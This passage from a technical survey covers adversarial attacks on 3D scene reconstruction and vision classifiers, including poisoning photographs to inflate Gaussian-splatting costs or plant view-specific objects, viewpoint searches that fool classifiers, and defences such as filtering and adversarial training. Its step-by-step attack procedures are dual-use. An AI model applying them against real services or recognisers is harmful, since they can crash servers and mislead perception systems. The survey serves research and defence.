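$$\theta^*=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i',\qquad \frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x_i'}=\frac1N$$

If a fitted value is the average of 100 photographs, changing one photograph by 8/255 moves it by only 0.08/255, while changing them all by 8/255 in the same direction moves it by the full 8/255. If the attacker picks each direction at random, the changes mostly cancel and the fitted value typically moves by about 0.8/255. In real scenes, colour may vary with viewing direction, which can reduce this averaging, but a poison that is consistent across views still has a large advantage.

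Attackers usually get around the two-level problem by using a surrogate, a scene they fit to their own copy of the photographs. The attacker holds the surrogate fixed while changing a photograph to increase the damage, then holds the photograph fixed while fitting the surrogate to it for one step, and repeats. Each step needs only an ordinary gradient. The method ignores how a change to a photograph would affect the rest of the fit, so it may miss the most damaging poison.

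### Poison-splat and the cost of fitting

*Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on companies that fit Gaussian scenes to photographs uploaded by users. The attack aims to use up the company's memory and computing time. Memory use and computing time both grow with the number of Gaussians, so the paper measures the damage by that number.

The number of Gaussians has no derivative, so Poison-splat maximises the images' total variation instead. Fitting adds Gaussians where the scene has fine detail, and images with more detail have a higher total variation. Texture attacks, by contrast, usually keep total variation low. A plain grey wall has a total variation of zero. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker can turn the wall into a faint checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by 32/255, and the fitting program then needs many small Gaussians to reproduce it.

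The attack starts by fitting a surrogate to the clean photographs, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a camera position at random and render the surrogate from there.
2. Starting from that rendering, take several signed gradient steps that increase total variation.
3. Clip the result to within ε of the clean photograph and save it as the poisoned version.
4. Move the surrogate one fitting step towards the poisoned photograph.

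The gradient in step 2 comes from the image alone and does not pass through the renderer. The surrogate keeps the views consistent. Once it has been fitted to a rough patch in one photograph, its renderings from other positions show the same patch, and the attack can roughen it further. When Lu and colleagues maximised total variation in each photograph separately, the victim's scene grew much less.

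The table shows results for five scenes. Each cell gives the values for clean photographs, poison limited to 16/255, and poison with no limit.

| Scene | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Fitting time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog (synthetic) | 0.19 → 1.15 → 4.27 | 3.3 → 29.1 → 46.7 | 9 → 17 → 39 |
| Ship (synthetic) | 0.27 → 1.07 → 4.32 | 3.6 → 16.3 → 79.1 | 9 → 16 → 44 |
| Room | 1.51 → 7.13 → 16.02 | 12.0 → 45.2 → 56.2 | 25 → 48 → 76 |
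| Bicycle | 5.79 → 10.13 → 25.27 | 17.3 → 26.4 → 61.8 | 33 → 44 → 81 |
| Courthouse | 0.60 → 0.73 → 3.39 | 11.1 → 12.4 → 29.2 | 14 → 14 → 25 |

On a scene of a model ship, the unlimited attack used nearly all the memory of an 80 GB graphics card, but it alters the photographs so heavily that anyone would notice. The limited attack is the more realistic threat, and its effect varies a lot between scenes.

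Memory use depends on more than the number of Gaussians. The clean bicycle scene has more Gaussians than the fully poisoned ship scene but needs less than a quarter of the memory, probably because the ship's Gaussians overlap more on the screen. Lu and colleagues suggest that the number of Gaussians falling in the same small tile of the image might be a better target.

An independent test on 38 scenes from three datasets, reported in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the limited attack's typical effect. Averaged over each dataset, the attack multiplied the number of Gaussians by 1.7 to 2.5, peak memory by 1.5 to 3.9, and fitting time by 1.3 to 1.6. Five scenes exceeded 24 GB of memory, the capacity of many common graphics cards, while one scene, "Palace", gained only 2% more Gaussians. The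 limited attack can therefore crash a server with such cards, but on most scenes it only increases fitting time and memory use.

The poison also works on Scaffold-GS, a variant of 3DGS that organises its Gaussians around anchor points. Photographs poisoned for ordinary 3DGS multiplied the number of Gaussians in four test scenes by 2.1 to 5.0. Memory use rose only 1.2 to 1.6 times, so the practical harm was smaller than you would expect from the number of Gaussians.

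Lu and colleagues found that capping the number of Gaussians as a defence ruins the reconstruction, because the program cannot separate real detail from poison. Chen and colleagues tested a cap of 0.8 million, and PSNR on the scene "garden" fell from 24.63 dB with no defence to 18.99 dB. This cap is very low, since "garden" needs 5.7 million Gaussians even with clean photographs. A cap suited to each scene would probably do less harm, but the company would have to estimate it from photographs that may be poisoned.

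### Objects that appear from one viewpoint

An attacker may instead want the scene to show something false from a particular viewpoint. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IPA-NeRF*, give the example of a stop sign that looks different from one position on the road and normal from everywhere else. Their attack trains a copy F′ of the victim's NeRF to minimise

$$\lVert I(F',v')-B\rVert^2+\eta\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(v')}\lVert I(F',v)-I_v\rVert^2$$

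Here I(F′,v) is the copy's rendering from viewpoint v, v′ is the chosen viewpoint, and B is the false image. The set 𝒩(v′) contains nearby viewpoints, and I_v is the correct image from viewpoint v. The second term keeps the illusion from spreading to nearby views, and η switches it on or off.

After a few such steps, the attack renders the copy from the victim's camera positions and clips each rendering to within ε of the clean photograph. The victim's NeRF trains on these images for a while, then the attack makes a fresh copy of it and repeats the process. The published procedure replaces the photographs repeatedly during training and outputs a finished NeRF. An attacker who can only supply a fixed set of photographs has less control.

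In *StealthAttack*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) re-ran IPA-NeRF on the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset with a budget of 32/255. They measured PSNR between the rendered and intended false object, so a higher value means a clearer illusion. An unattacked Gaussian scene scored 13.2 dB. The attack reached 16.0 dB on one type of NeRF and 17.6 dB on another, but when adapted to 3DGS it scored 13.2 dB, so it had essentially no effect there. They shortened the NeRF training to 15,000 steps, which may have weakened the original attack.

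Their explanation is that 3DGS requires the photographs to agree. Suppose an attacker pastes a red car into one photograph out of 50. A Gaussian that draws the car also appears in the renderings for other photographs that look through the same space, and makes those renderings match worse. If the true red value is 0.2 and the car's is 0.8, a single fixed colour fitted to all 50 photographs by least squares would be 0.212. The usual fitting loss relies mainly on absolute differences, which favour the majority value, so the fitted value would be close to 0.2 and the car would disappear as noise would.

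StealthAttack therefore also places Gaussians directly in the scene's initial point cloud, which brings it close to an edit of the scene file. It divides the scene into a grid of cells and adds up the opacity ρ(s) of the Gaussians in each cell s. It then smooths the result into a density that it can evaluate at any point:

$$f(\mathbf x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}K_h\big(\mathbf x-\mathbf c(s)\big)\,\rho(s)$$

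S is the set of cells, **c**(s) is the centre of a cell, and K_h is a bell curve of width h. For every pixel of the false object, the attack follows the ray from the chosen camera to the nearest real surface, finds the point with the lowest density along it, and puts a Gaussian of that pixel's colour there. Ke and colleagues want places that other cameras don't cover or that existing objects hide from them. Low density is an imperfect guide to such places, because the open air in the middle of a room is empty but visible from everywhere.

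The attack also adds random noise to every photograph except the one with the false object. The noise starts strong and fades to zero during fitting, which weakens the agreement between the other views while the false object forms in the scene. The table shows what each part of the attack contributes on seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. Ke and colleagues count an attack as successful if the false object scores above 25 dB and the other views lose no more than 3 dB.

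| What the attacker changes | False object (dB) | Other views (dB) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0 of 7 |
| One photograph and the noise | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0 of 7 |
| One photograph and the initial points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 | 27.76 | 7 of 7 |

The inserted points account for nearly all of the attack's effect. The attack needs access to the initial point cloud, and the noise schedule also needs control over the training program, so these results are weak evidence of what someone who can only upload photographs could do.

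The illusion was also weaker where many cameras see the same space. On scenes from the Free dataset, it scored 29.94 dB from the viewpoint with the least coverage but 17.53 dB from the one with the most, slightly below the better of the two IPA-NeRF runs. On Tanks and Temples, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, the average was 21.33 dB, below the paper's threshold for success.

### Photographs that mislead a classifier

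Poisoned photographs meant to fool a recogniser must produce a fitted scene whose rendered images still fool it. *NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group that developed IPA-NeRF, achieves this by attaching the perturbation to the object's surface.

They first fit a NeRF to clean images. For each pixel in three chosen views, they find the point on the ray that contributes most to the pixel's colour and store it, along with an adjustable colour change z. At 800 by 800 pixels, three views give 1.92 million points. A pixel in any view then takes its perturbation from the stored points nearest to the surface it shows:

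$$\delta(\mathbf x)=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k\propto e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where **x** is the surface point, d_k its distance to stored point k, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Because the formula is differentiable, the classifier's gradient reaches the values z, and every photograph of a given spot receives nearly the same change.

The simple version, NeRFail-S, takes signed gradient steps and clips the values to the budget. The full version searches for the smallest change that moves each image across the nearest class boundary. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new NeRF on the poisoned images and measured how often the classifier mislabelled its renderings. The table compares both versions with an ordinary attack on each image separately and with a universal perturbation.

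| Attack | Inception v3, attacked images | Inception v3, new views after refitting | ViT-B/16, attacked images | ViT-B/16, new views after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images | 59.3% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| Universal pattern | 46.8% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| NeRFail | 66.0% | 42.4% | 98.9% | 77.9% |
| NeRFail-S | 72.6% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Both ordinary attacks almost vanish during refitting, as the averaging example suggests. A fixed pattern also fails, because it stays in the same place in every image while the object's position changes.

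NeRFail needs a large perturbation budget. Its success rate from new views after refitting was 92% at 32/255, 52% at 16/255 and only 2% at the more usual 8/255. The rate also varied between objects, from 99% for a microphone to 16% for a ship. The classifiers were trained on the dataset's small set of synthetic objects, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a general-purpose classifier.

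Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, did attack a general-purpose model, CLIP, and used a simpler method. A segmentation program marks the object in each photograph, and repeated signed gradient steps change only the pixels inside that mask. The attack alters each photograph separately, without enforcing consistency between views. Zeybey and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian scene to 35 attacked photographs of each of eight objects and kept six camera positions per object for testing.

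Poisoning the photographs reduced CLIP's accuracy on them from 94.9% to 2.1%. On renderings from the 35 fitted positions, accuracy was 95.4% for clean scenes and 12.5% for poisoned ones. From the six new positions, it was 91.2% for clean scenes and 35.4% for poisoned ones. The couch raises both poisoned averages because the mask covered only one of the two couches in the scene. Without the couch, those averages are about 3% and 29%.

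This seems to contradict NeRFail, where separately attacked images had almost no effect after refitting. The difference may come from overfitting. A Gaussian scene fitted to only 35 small photographs, with colours that vary with viewing direction, can reproduce much of each photograph's noise from the position where it was taken. The fire hydrant results fit this explanation, since CLIP recognised the hydrant in 8.5% of renderings from fitted positions but in five of the six from new ones.

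Zeybey and colleagues describe the noise as nearly imperceptible, but their algorithm sets no perturbation budget and only keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. They also did not test random noise of the same size, which might have damaged some of the fitted scenes too.

### Filtering out the poison

Two defences from early 2026 try to remove the fine patterns that Poison-splat adds. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) filters the photographs before fitting. It uses a wavelet transform to split each image into a coarse version and three layers of fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, then sets those layers to zero and rebuilds the image. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average, which would erase the faint checkerboard on the grey wall. Wider patterns survive, so an attacker who knew of the filter could use those.

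Some of the remaining poison is consistent across views, and fitting tends to reproduce it with long, thin Gaussians. Qiao and colleagues therefore penalise Gaussians whose lengths along their three axes differ by more than a set amount.

Chen and colleagues leave the photographs alone and change the fitting. Their defence prunes the scene every 100 steps, using a weight that depends on each Gaussian's thinnest dimension σ:

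$$W=\big(1-e^{-2\pi^2t^2\sigma^2}\big)^2$$

At the paper's setting of t = 8, a Gaussian with σ = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.92, and one with σ = 0.01 gets 0.014. The program multiplies this weight by the number of times rays from a sample of views hit the Gaussian, then deletes the lowest-scoring 3% to 5% of Gaussians. Thin Gaussians that few rays hit are therefore deleted first. Real walls and tabletops also produce thin, flat Gaussians, so keeping these depends on their ray count.

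A second part of the defence analyses the fine detail in each rendering by direction. Chen and colleagues observed that this detail is spread fairly evenly over all directions in clean images, whereas poison concentrates it in a few. They divide the directions into 36 bins and penalise

$$L_{\text{ani}}=1-\frac{H}{\log 36},\qquad H=-\sum_{b=1}^{36}P_b\log P_b$$

where P_b is the share of the detail in bin b. The penalty is 0 if all bins are equal and 1 if a single bin holds everything. Railings or a brick wall would also score badly, so the penalty may remove some real detail. The defence also penalises total variation, the quantity that Poison-splat maximises.

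Both papers test their defence on Mip-NeRF 360 with poison limited to 16/255. The table gives the average number of Gaussians in millions.

| Photographs and fitting method | DefenseSplat | Spectral defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary fitting | 2.62 | 3.19 |
| Poisoned, ordinary fitting | 5.91 | 7.05 |
| Poisoned, with defence | 2.16 | 1.88 |
| Clean, with defence | 1.79 | 0.95 |

Either defence brings a poisoned scene below its normal size, but image quality recovers only partly. DefenseSplat raised average PSNR under attack from 25.18 to 27.47 dB, compared with 29.06 dB for ordinary fitting on clean photographs. An existing method that only removes redundant Gaussians cut their number to 3.00 million but left PSNR at 24.95 dB, which suggests that the photographs need cleaning too. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the spectral defence raised PSNR by only 0.1 to 0.7 dB on eight of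 the nine scenes, and from 27.14 to 29.07 dB on the ninth, "bonsai".

A company would have to apply a defence to every customer's photographs, so its effect on clean ones matters. DefenseSplat lowered PSNR on clean photographs by 0.27 dB on Mip-NeRF 360 and 0.73 dB on Tanks and Temples, a small loss for most uses. The spectral defence removed about 70% of the Gaussians from clean Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. Chen and colleagues' table for clean photographs gives the number of Gaussians and memory use but not image quality, so it does not show how much real detail was lost.

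The filter is less effective against stronger poison. At 64/255, DefenseSplat raised PSNR on Tanks and Temples from 15.55 dB to only 19.38 dB. Neither paper tests its defence against planted objects or poison aimed at a classifier. NeRFail would be an interesting test because its perturbations are consistent across views and don't have to consist of fine detail.

### Owners who poison their own photographs

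The same methods can protect people who don't want others to reconstruct their homes or belongings from published photographs. *Shielding the Unseen* (2023) poisons photographs so that a NeRF fitted to them fails. It solves the two-level problem with PGD but shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their colours. Fitting relies on rays from different cameras meeting at the same surface point, and small shifts prevent this. The paper reports significant damage to NeRFs across 29 real scenes, with changes too small for people to see. Geometry Cloak, described earlier, has a similar aim but targets a feed-forward network.

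Owners of finished Gaussian scenes worry instead that someone will edit their scenes without permission. Many editing programs take a written instruction such as "make the car green", render the scene from several positions, use an image generator to change the renderings, refit the Gaussians to the changed images, and repeat. *AdLift* (2025) adds perturbations to the scene that are meant to disrupt this kind of editing from every viewpoint. Perturbing a single image would not be enough, because the program makes new renderings in every round.

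The owner must choose which of the Gaussians' parameters to perturb. According to the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026), perturbing only the colour coefficients is easy to detect statistically and may protect too little against editing. Perturbing positions, shapes and opacities as well gives stronger protection but can visibly damage the scene. *GuardMarkGS* (2026) combines protection against editing with a hidden watermark, because a watermark alone can prove ownership after a leak but can't prevent editing.

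Unlike many ordinary attackers, owners who add protective perturbations to their photographs must publish first and cannot update copies that others have downloaded, while a copier can keep trying new filters and newer reconstruction programs. A filter like DefenseSplat's might remove some of the protection, although Qiao and colleagues did not test this. The copier can also take new photographs if the subject is a building or a public place.

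## Can gradients find viewpoints and lighting that cause errors?

Gradients can find such viewpoints and lighting, but random guessing often works too. A pose or viewpoint takes only six numbers to describe, and many image classifiers fail over so much of that space that a tester hardly needs to search. Optimisation helps more when errors are rare, or when the tester wants a particular wrong label or a whole region of viewpoints that cause errors.

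### Three million random poses per object

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li et al., 2018) tested the classifier Inception-v3 on 3D meshes of objects from 30 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a photo collection. Most were objects a self-driving car might encounter, such as school buses and traffic lights. Each object could appear at any angle and anywhere in the frame, near or far, against a plain grey background.

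Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time in ordinary views, with the object upright and fairly close. In random poses, its accuracy on the median object was only 3.09%, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that it misclassifies 97% of poses. Accuracy in random poses ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.9% for an umbrella.

The 97% includes upside-down buses and cars seen from directly below, and Alcorn and colleagues call classifying arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. ImageNet's narrow labels also lower accuracy. Results were worst for the jeep, moving van, beach wagon and minivan, which all have similar classes among the 1,000. But narrow labels can't explain all the errors, because the detector YOLOv3, which has broader classes such as "car" and "truck", failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, compared with 19% of those it had confidently classified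 correctly.

The failures probably come mostly from rotation rather than distance. In the same random test, Inception-v3 misclassified three footballs, which look much the same from every side, in only 4% to 5% of poses.

Small changes in pose could also cause errors. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, the researchers tried 100 random values for each pose parameter, changing one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 10.3 degrees of yaw, 8.0 of pitch or 9.2 of roll. The random angles were 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the test may have missed smaller rotations that cause errors.

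Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the confidently misclassified poses also fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

### Random search against gradients

Random guessing finds an error in this space in about one try, so Alcorn and colleagues compared search methods on the harder task of producing a specific wrong label. For each object, they targeted each of the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random poses. Every run started from the best of 300 random poses and continued for 100 iterations.

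| Method | Runs that produced the target label | Typical confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences estimate a derivative without any backpropagation, by rendering the scene with one parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\approx\frac{L(w_i+h/2)-L(w_i-h/2)}{h}$$

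where w_i is one of the pose parameters and h = 0.001. The method stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gave nine parameters and therefore 18 renderings per step. Random search tries one new pose per iteration, so it used far fewer renderings in the same 100 iterations. With equal numbers, the gap between 78% and 92% would probably shrink.

The differentiable renderer's poor result is stronger evidence about that renderer, the *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, than about gradients in general. It uses artificial gradients at edges, which do not match the image it draws. This mismatch matters more for pose than for texture, because turning an object moves all its outlines. Alcorn and colleagues found the gradients surprisingly noisy. They caution that differences in lighting and set-up prevent a direct comparison with the other two methods. They had also chosen the target labels using the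 ordinary renderer.

### Why a gradient helps less here

A backward pass usually takes a few times as much computation as a rendering, regardless of the number of parameters. Finite differences need two renderings per parameter, or 12 for a six-number pose and about 6 million for the car texture described earlier. Backpropagation therefore saves little computation for the pose.

A gradient also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a pose. Suppose a classifier's confidence in the correct label varies with the yaw angle θ as

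$$p(\theta)=0.5+0.4\cos\theta+0.05\cos 24\theta$$

The broad trend falls from the front of the object to the back, and a small ripple repeats every 15 degrees. The ripple is an eighth as high as the trend, but its steepest slope is three times the trend's (1.2 against 0.4 per radian). Gradient descent in small steps therefore stops in a dip less than 10 degrees from its starting point. Random search does not get stuck in these dips and has a good chance of landing near the back of the object within a few tries.

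Alcorn and colleagues' plots of accuracy against pitch and roll show this kind of rugged landscape, with correct classifications in small, isolated regions. Random search works well if the wanted error isn't too rare. If 1% of poses produce the error, 300 random poses have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one pose in a million does, they will almost certainly miss it.

### When the change must be hard to see

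In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) asked whether changes to physical properties can fool a network while barely altering the image. They used a differentiable renderer that takes surface normals, lighting and material as inputs, and allowed no pixel to change by more than 18 on the 0–255 scale. They attacked two classifiers of rendered objects and a network that answers questions about scenes of simple shapes. The table gives success rates for white-box attacks.

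| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% | 48.7% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4% | 94.9% | 90.7% |

The normals are represented as an image with two angles per pixel, about 400,000 numbers at the paper's resolution. Each number mainly affects one spot, whereas a change in lighting or material affects many pixels together. Zeng and colleagues attribute the normals attack's high success rate to this local control. The paper describes no constraint that would make the altered normals fit together into a real surface, so they may not correspond to a physically possible shape.

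Zeng and colleagues used Blender to render more realistic images. Blender provides no gradients, so they estimated them with finite differences. The attack adjusted 14 numbers: three each for the object's colour, position and rotation, and five for the lights. Its loss included a penalty for changing the image. Only 14 of 102 attacks on AlexNet and 6 of 102 on ResNet-34 succeeded, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded 99 and 102 times, respectively.

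These rates are lower than the 97% from random poses because the two experiments allow very different changes. Turning a car by 10 degrees moves its outline and greatly alters many pixels, so even this ordinary change of pose incurs a large penalty. An attacker who only has to keep the object recognisable can make much larger changes.

The small number of parameters makes a successful attack easier to explain. Zeng and colleagues tested each combination of the colour, position, rotation and lighting changes separately. In one image, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the colour change lowered confidence in the correct label by a further 26%.

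They also tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks on AlexNet by adjusting normals, lighting and material. The wrong label remained in only 8 of the 233 images, and most of the others went back to the correct label. Ordinary physical changes are therefore unlikely to produce these pixel patterns by accident.

Hull and colleagues count only two attacks on lighting in their survey, compared with five on pose, and attribute the gap to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a scene. Lighting should suit gradient-based attacks, such as Liu and colleagues', better than pose does, because changing a lamp's brightness doesn't move edges in the image.

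### ViewFool looks for a region

Alcorn and colleagues needed a mesh of every object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a NeRF to about 100 images of an object, which allows tests on real objects with no existing 3D model. The attack then searches over the camera's rotation and position, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable.

A single bad viewpoint is of limited use outside the computer. A photographer can't place a camera exactly, and the NeRF differs slightly from the object, so an error may depend on a flaw in the rendering. Dong and colleagues therefore look for a probability distribution p over viewpoints **v** that solves

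$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb E_{\mathbf v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(\mathbf v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where R renders the view, f is the classifier, L is its loss and y is the correct label. H is the entropy, which is larger for wider distributions. Without this term, the best distribution would collapse onto the single worst viewpoint.

The distribution starts as a bell curve in each of the six dimensions, and an S-shaped function keeps the results within the permitted ranges. Doubling the width of a bell curve adds 0.69 to its entropy. With λ = 0.01, doubling all six widths while the curves are narrow would add about 0.04 to the objective through the entropy term, so the objective still rises if the average loss falls by less than that. The typical spread in yaw was 4.6 degrees without the entropy term and 21.6 degrees with it.

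Although a NeRF is differentiable, ViewFool does not backpropagate the classifier's gradient through it. Dong and colleagues calculated that doing so for one image of 400 by 400 pixels, with 128 samples per ray, would need more than 300 GB of graphics memory. An attacker could avoid this limit because the rays are independent of one another. The attacker would render the image without storing intermediate results, get ∂L/∂I from the classifier, then render again in small batches and backpropagate through each.

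ViewFool instead estimates the gradient from the losses at random viewpoints near the current centre. For a curve with centre μ and width σ, the estimate for the centre is

$$\hat g_\mu=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(L_j\,\sigma\varepsilon_j-2\lambda\tanh(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_j)\big)$$

where ε_j is a random number from a standard bell curve and L_j is the loss at the resulting viewpoint. Suppose σ is 0.2, and one sample with ε = 1 has a loss of 3 while another with ε = −1 has a loss of 1. The first part averages (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the centre moves towards the higher loss. The second part comes from the entropy term and pulls the centre back towards the middle of the permitted range. The attack uses 50 samples for each of 100 steps, or 5,000 renderings, and needs only the classifier's outputs.

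Averaging over nearby viewpoints also shrinks the ripples that stop ordinary gradient descent. In the earlier example, weighting the average by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees reduces the ripples to about a ninth of their height and leaves the broad trend almost unchanged.

### Results on rendered and real objects

Dong and colleagues first tested 100 synthetic objects, which let them compare the NeRF with the original 3D model. The table shows the share of images each classifier got wrong.

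| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints, NeRF | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Viewpoints drawn from ViewFool's distribution, NeRF | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, original model | 91% | 88% |

Without the entropy term, the last row would be 87% for ResNet-50 and 77% for ViT-B/16, differences of 4 and 11 objects out of 100.

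The first row is a weak baseline for a search because it gives the average result of random viewpoints, not the best one. If half of all viewpoints cause an error, ten random tries will find one 99.9% of the time. The optimisation improves on random search by finding a region where nearly every viewpoint fails.

ViewFool's search adds more over random sampling when a classifier fails less often on random viewpoints. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later ran the same comparison on other networks in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. EfficientNet-B0 misclassified 79.2% of random viewpoints and 95.6% of ViewFool's. Swin-B, a stronger network, misclassified 19.9% and 73.9% respectively.

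To test real objects, Dong and colleagues photographed eight of them with a phone, fitted a NeRF to each, and ran the attack on ResNet-50. They then filmed each object from around the viewpoint the attack had found and classified 100 frames. The error rate was 81% to 100% for two warplanes and a school bus (evidently models, as they stood on white paper), a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe and a French loaf. It was 0% for an orange, which fits the earlier results for footballs. The high error rates show that the errors persist when the camera is slightly misplaced. However, the experiment has no matching videos from random positions, so it doesn't show how much worse these viewpoints are than others.

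A camera search can also target a particular wrong answer. Hull and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Shahreza and Marcel that reconstructs a person's face as a NeRF from the template stored by a face-recognition system. The attack then optimises the camera's rotation to find a view that the system accepts as that person.

Dong and colleagues turned their renderings into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 images from viewpoints that fool ResNet-50. They tested 40 classifiers, most of which scored 70% to 80% on natural viewpoints. The best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer called MAE ViT-H. Networks trained to resist pixel noise also did poorly. All 40 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. Current vision-language models learn from much larger and more varied image collections, so these scores are a poor guide to how those models, or robot policies built on them,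 would perform.

### Training on bad viewpoints

One remedy is to train classifiers on the viewpoints that fool them. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet and their 30 objects. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The researchers suspected that 30 objects were too few and that the network might have relied on the grey background.

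Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, keeping one object in each class for testing. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves

$$\min_{W}\sum_i\max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb E_{\mathbf v\sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(\mathbf v)),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

where W stands for the classifier's weights, R_i renders object i and p_i is the distribution of bad viewpoints for that object. The inner problem is ViewFool's, except that each distribution combines 15 bell curves so that it can cover several separate bad regions. The outer problem trains the classifier to withstand them.

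Solving the inner problem for every object at every step would take too long, so VIAT renders with Instant-NGP, a fast kind of NeRF. After the first round, it also updates the viewpoint distribution of only one object per class in each pass through the data. Objects of the same class, such as different sofas, tend to have similar bad viewpoints, so half the time training uses the distribution of another object in the class. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on adversarial viewpoints.

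| Training data | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renderings from usual viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renderings from random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus adversarial viewpoints (VIAT) | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

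VIAT barely reduced accuracy on photographs, which is unusual for adversarial training. Training on random viewpoints provided nearly half of VIAT's gain for ResNet-50 and about 70% for ViT-B/16 without needing an attack during training, though Ruan and colleagues conclude that random viewpoints have great limitations as training data. The main burden of either method is collecting the 3D data, which requires many images of several objects in every class.

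The gains were much smaller outside the renderings used in this test. On ImageNet-V, the earlier project's set of images from adversarial viewpoints, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0%. On real video frames of five kinds of object, the improvement ranged from 0.5 percentage points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%.

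These photographs contain fewer extreme viewpoints, so there was less to gain. But the modest improvement on ImageNet-V suggests that the network also learned features specific to its training renderings. On a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, the VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.5%, while the best conventionally trained network scored 29.4%. This gap may overstate the benefit of VIAT, because the benchmark's 1,000 objects come from the same 100 classes as the 900 training objects and probably include them.

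Like accuracy under PGD, all these figures are only upper bounds on robustness. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds ViewRS, which gives a certified radius, a range of viewpoint changes within which the prediction provably stays the same. Such a guarantee is more realistic for a viewpoint, which is described by only six numbers, than for a texture with millions.

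## What part does high dimension play in these attacks?

High dimension lets an attacker combine a huge number of tiny changes into one large effect. A photograph has more than a hundred thousand pixel values, a Gaussian scene can have millions of parameters, and the gradient gives a useful direction in which to change each one. But the number of parameters only roughly indicates a 3D attacker's power, because the renderer mixes them before the recogniser receives an image.

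### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For such a classifier, the fast gradient sign method is the best possible attack within a budget of ε per input, and it changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

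where n is the number of inputs, w_i are the weights and m is their average size.

A typical ImageNet classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose the score is linear, every weight has size 0.001, and an attack changes each input by ε = 8/255. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00003, but together they lower it by about 4.7 because they all push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.012, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. If the score is the log-odds that the image shows a car, the attack lowers a confidence of 95% to 14%, while the random change lowers it to 94.9%.

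Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy to read. They also found that training with random noise of the same size gave a neural network little protection. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

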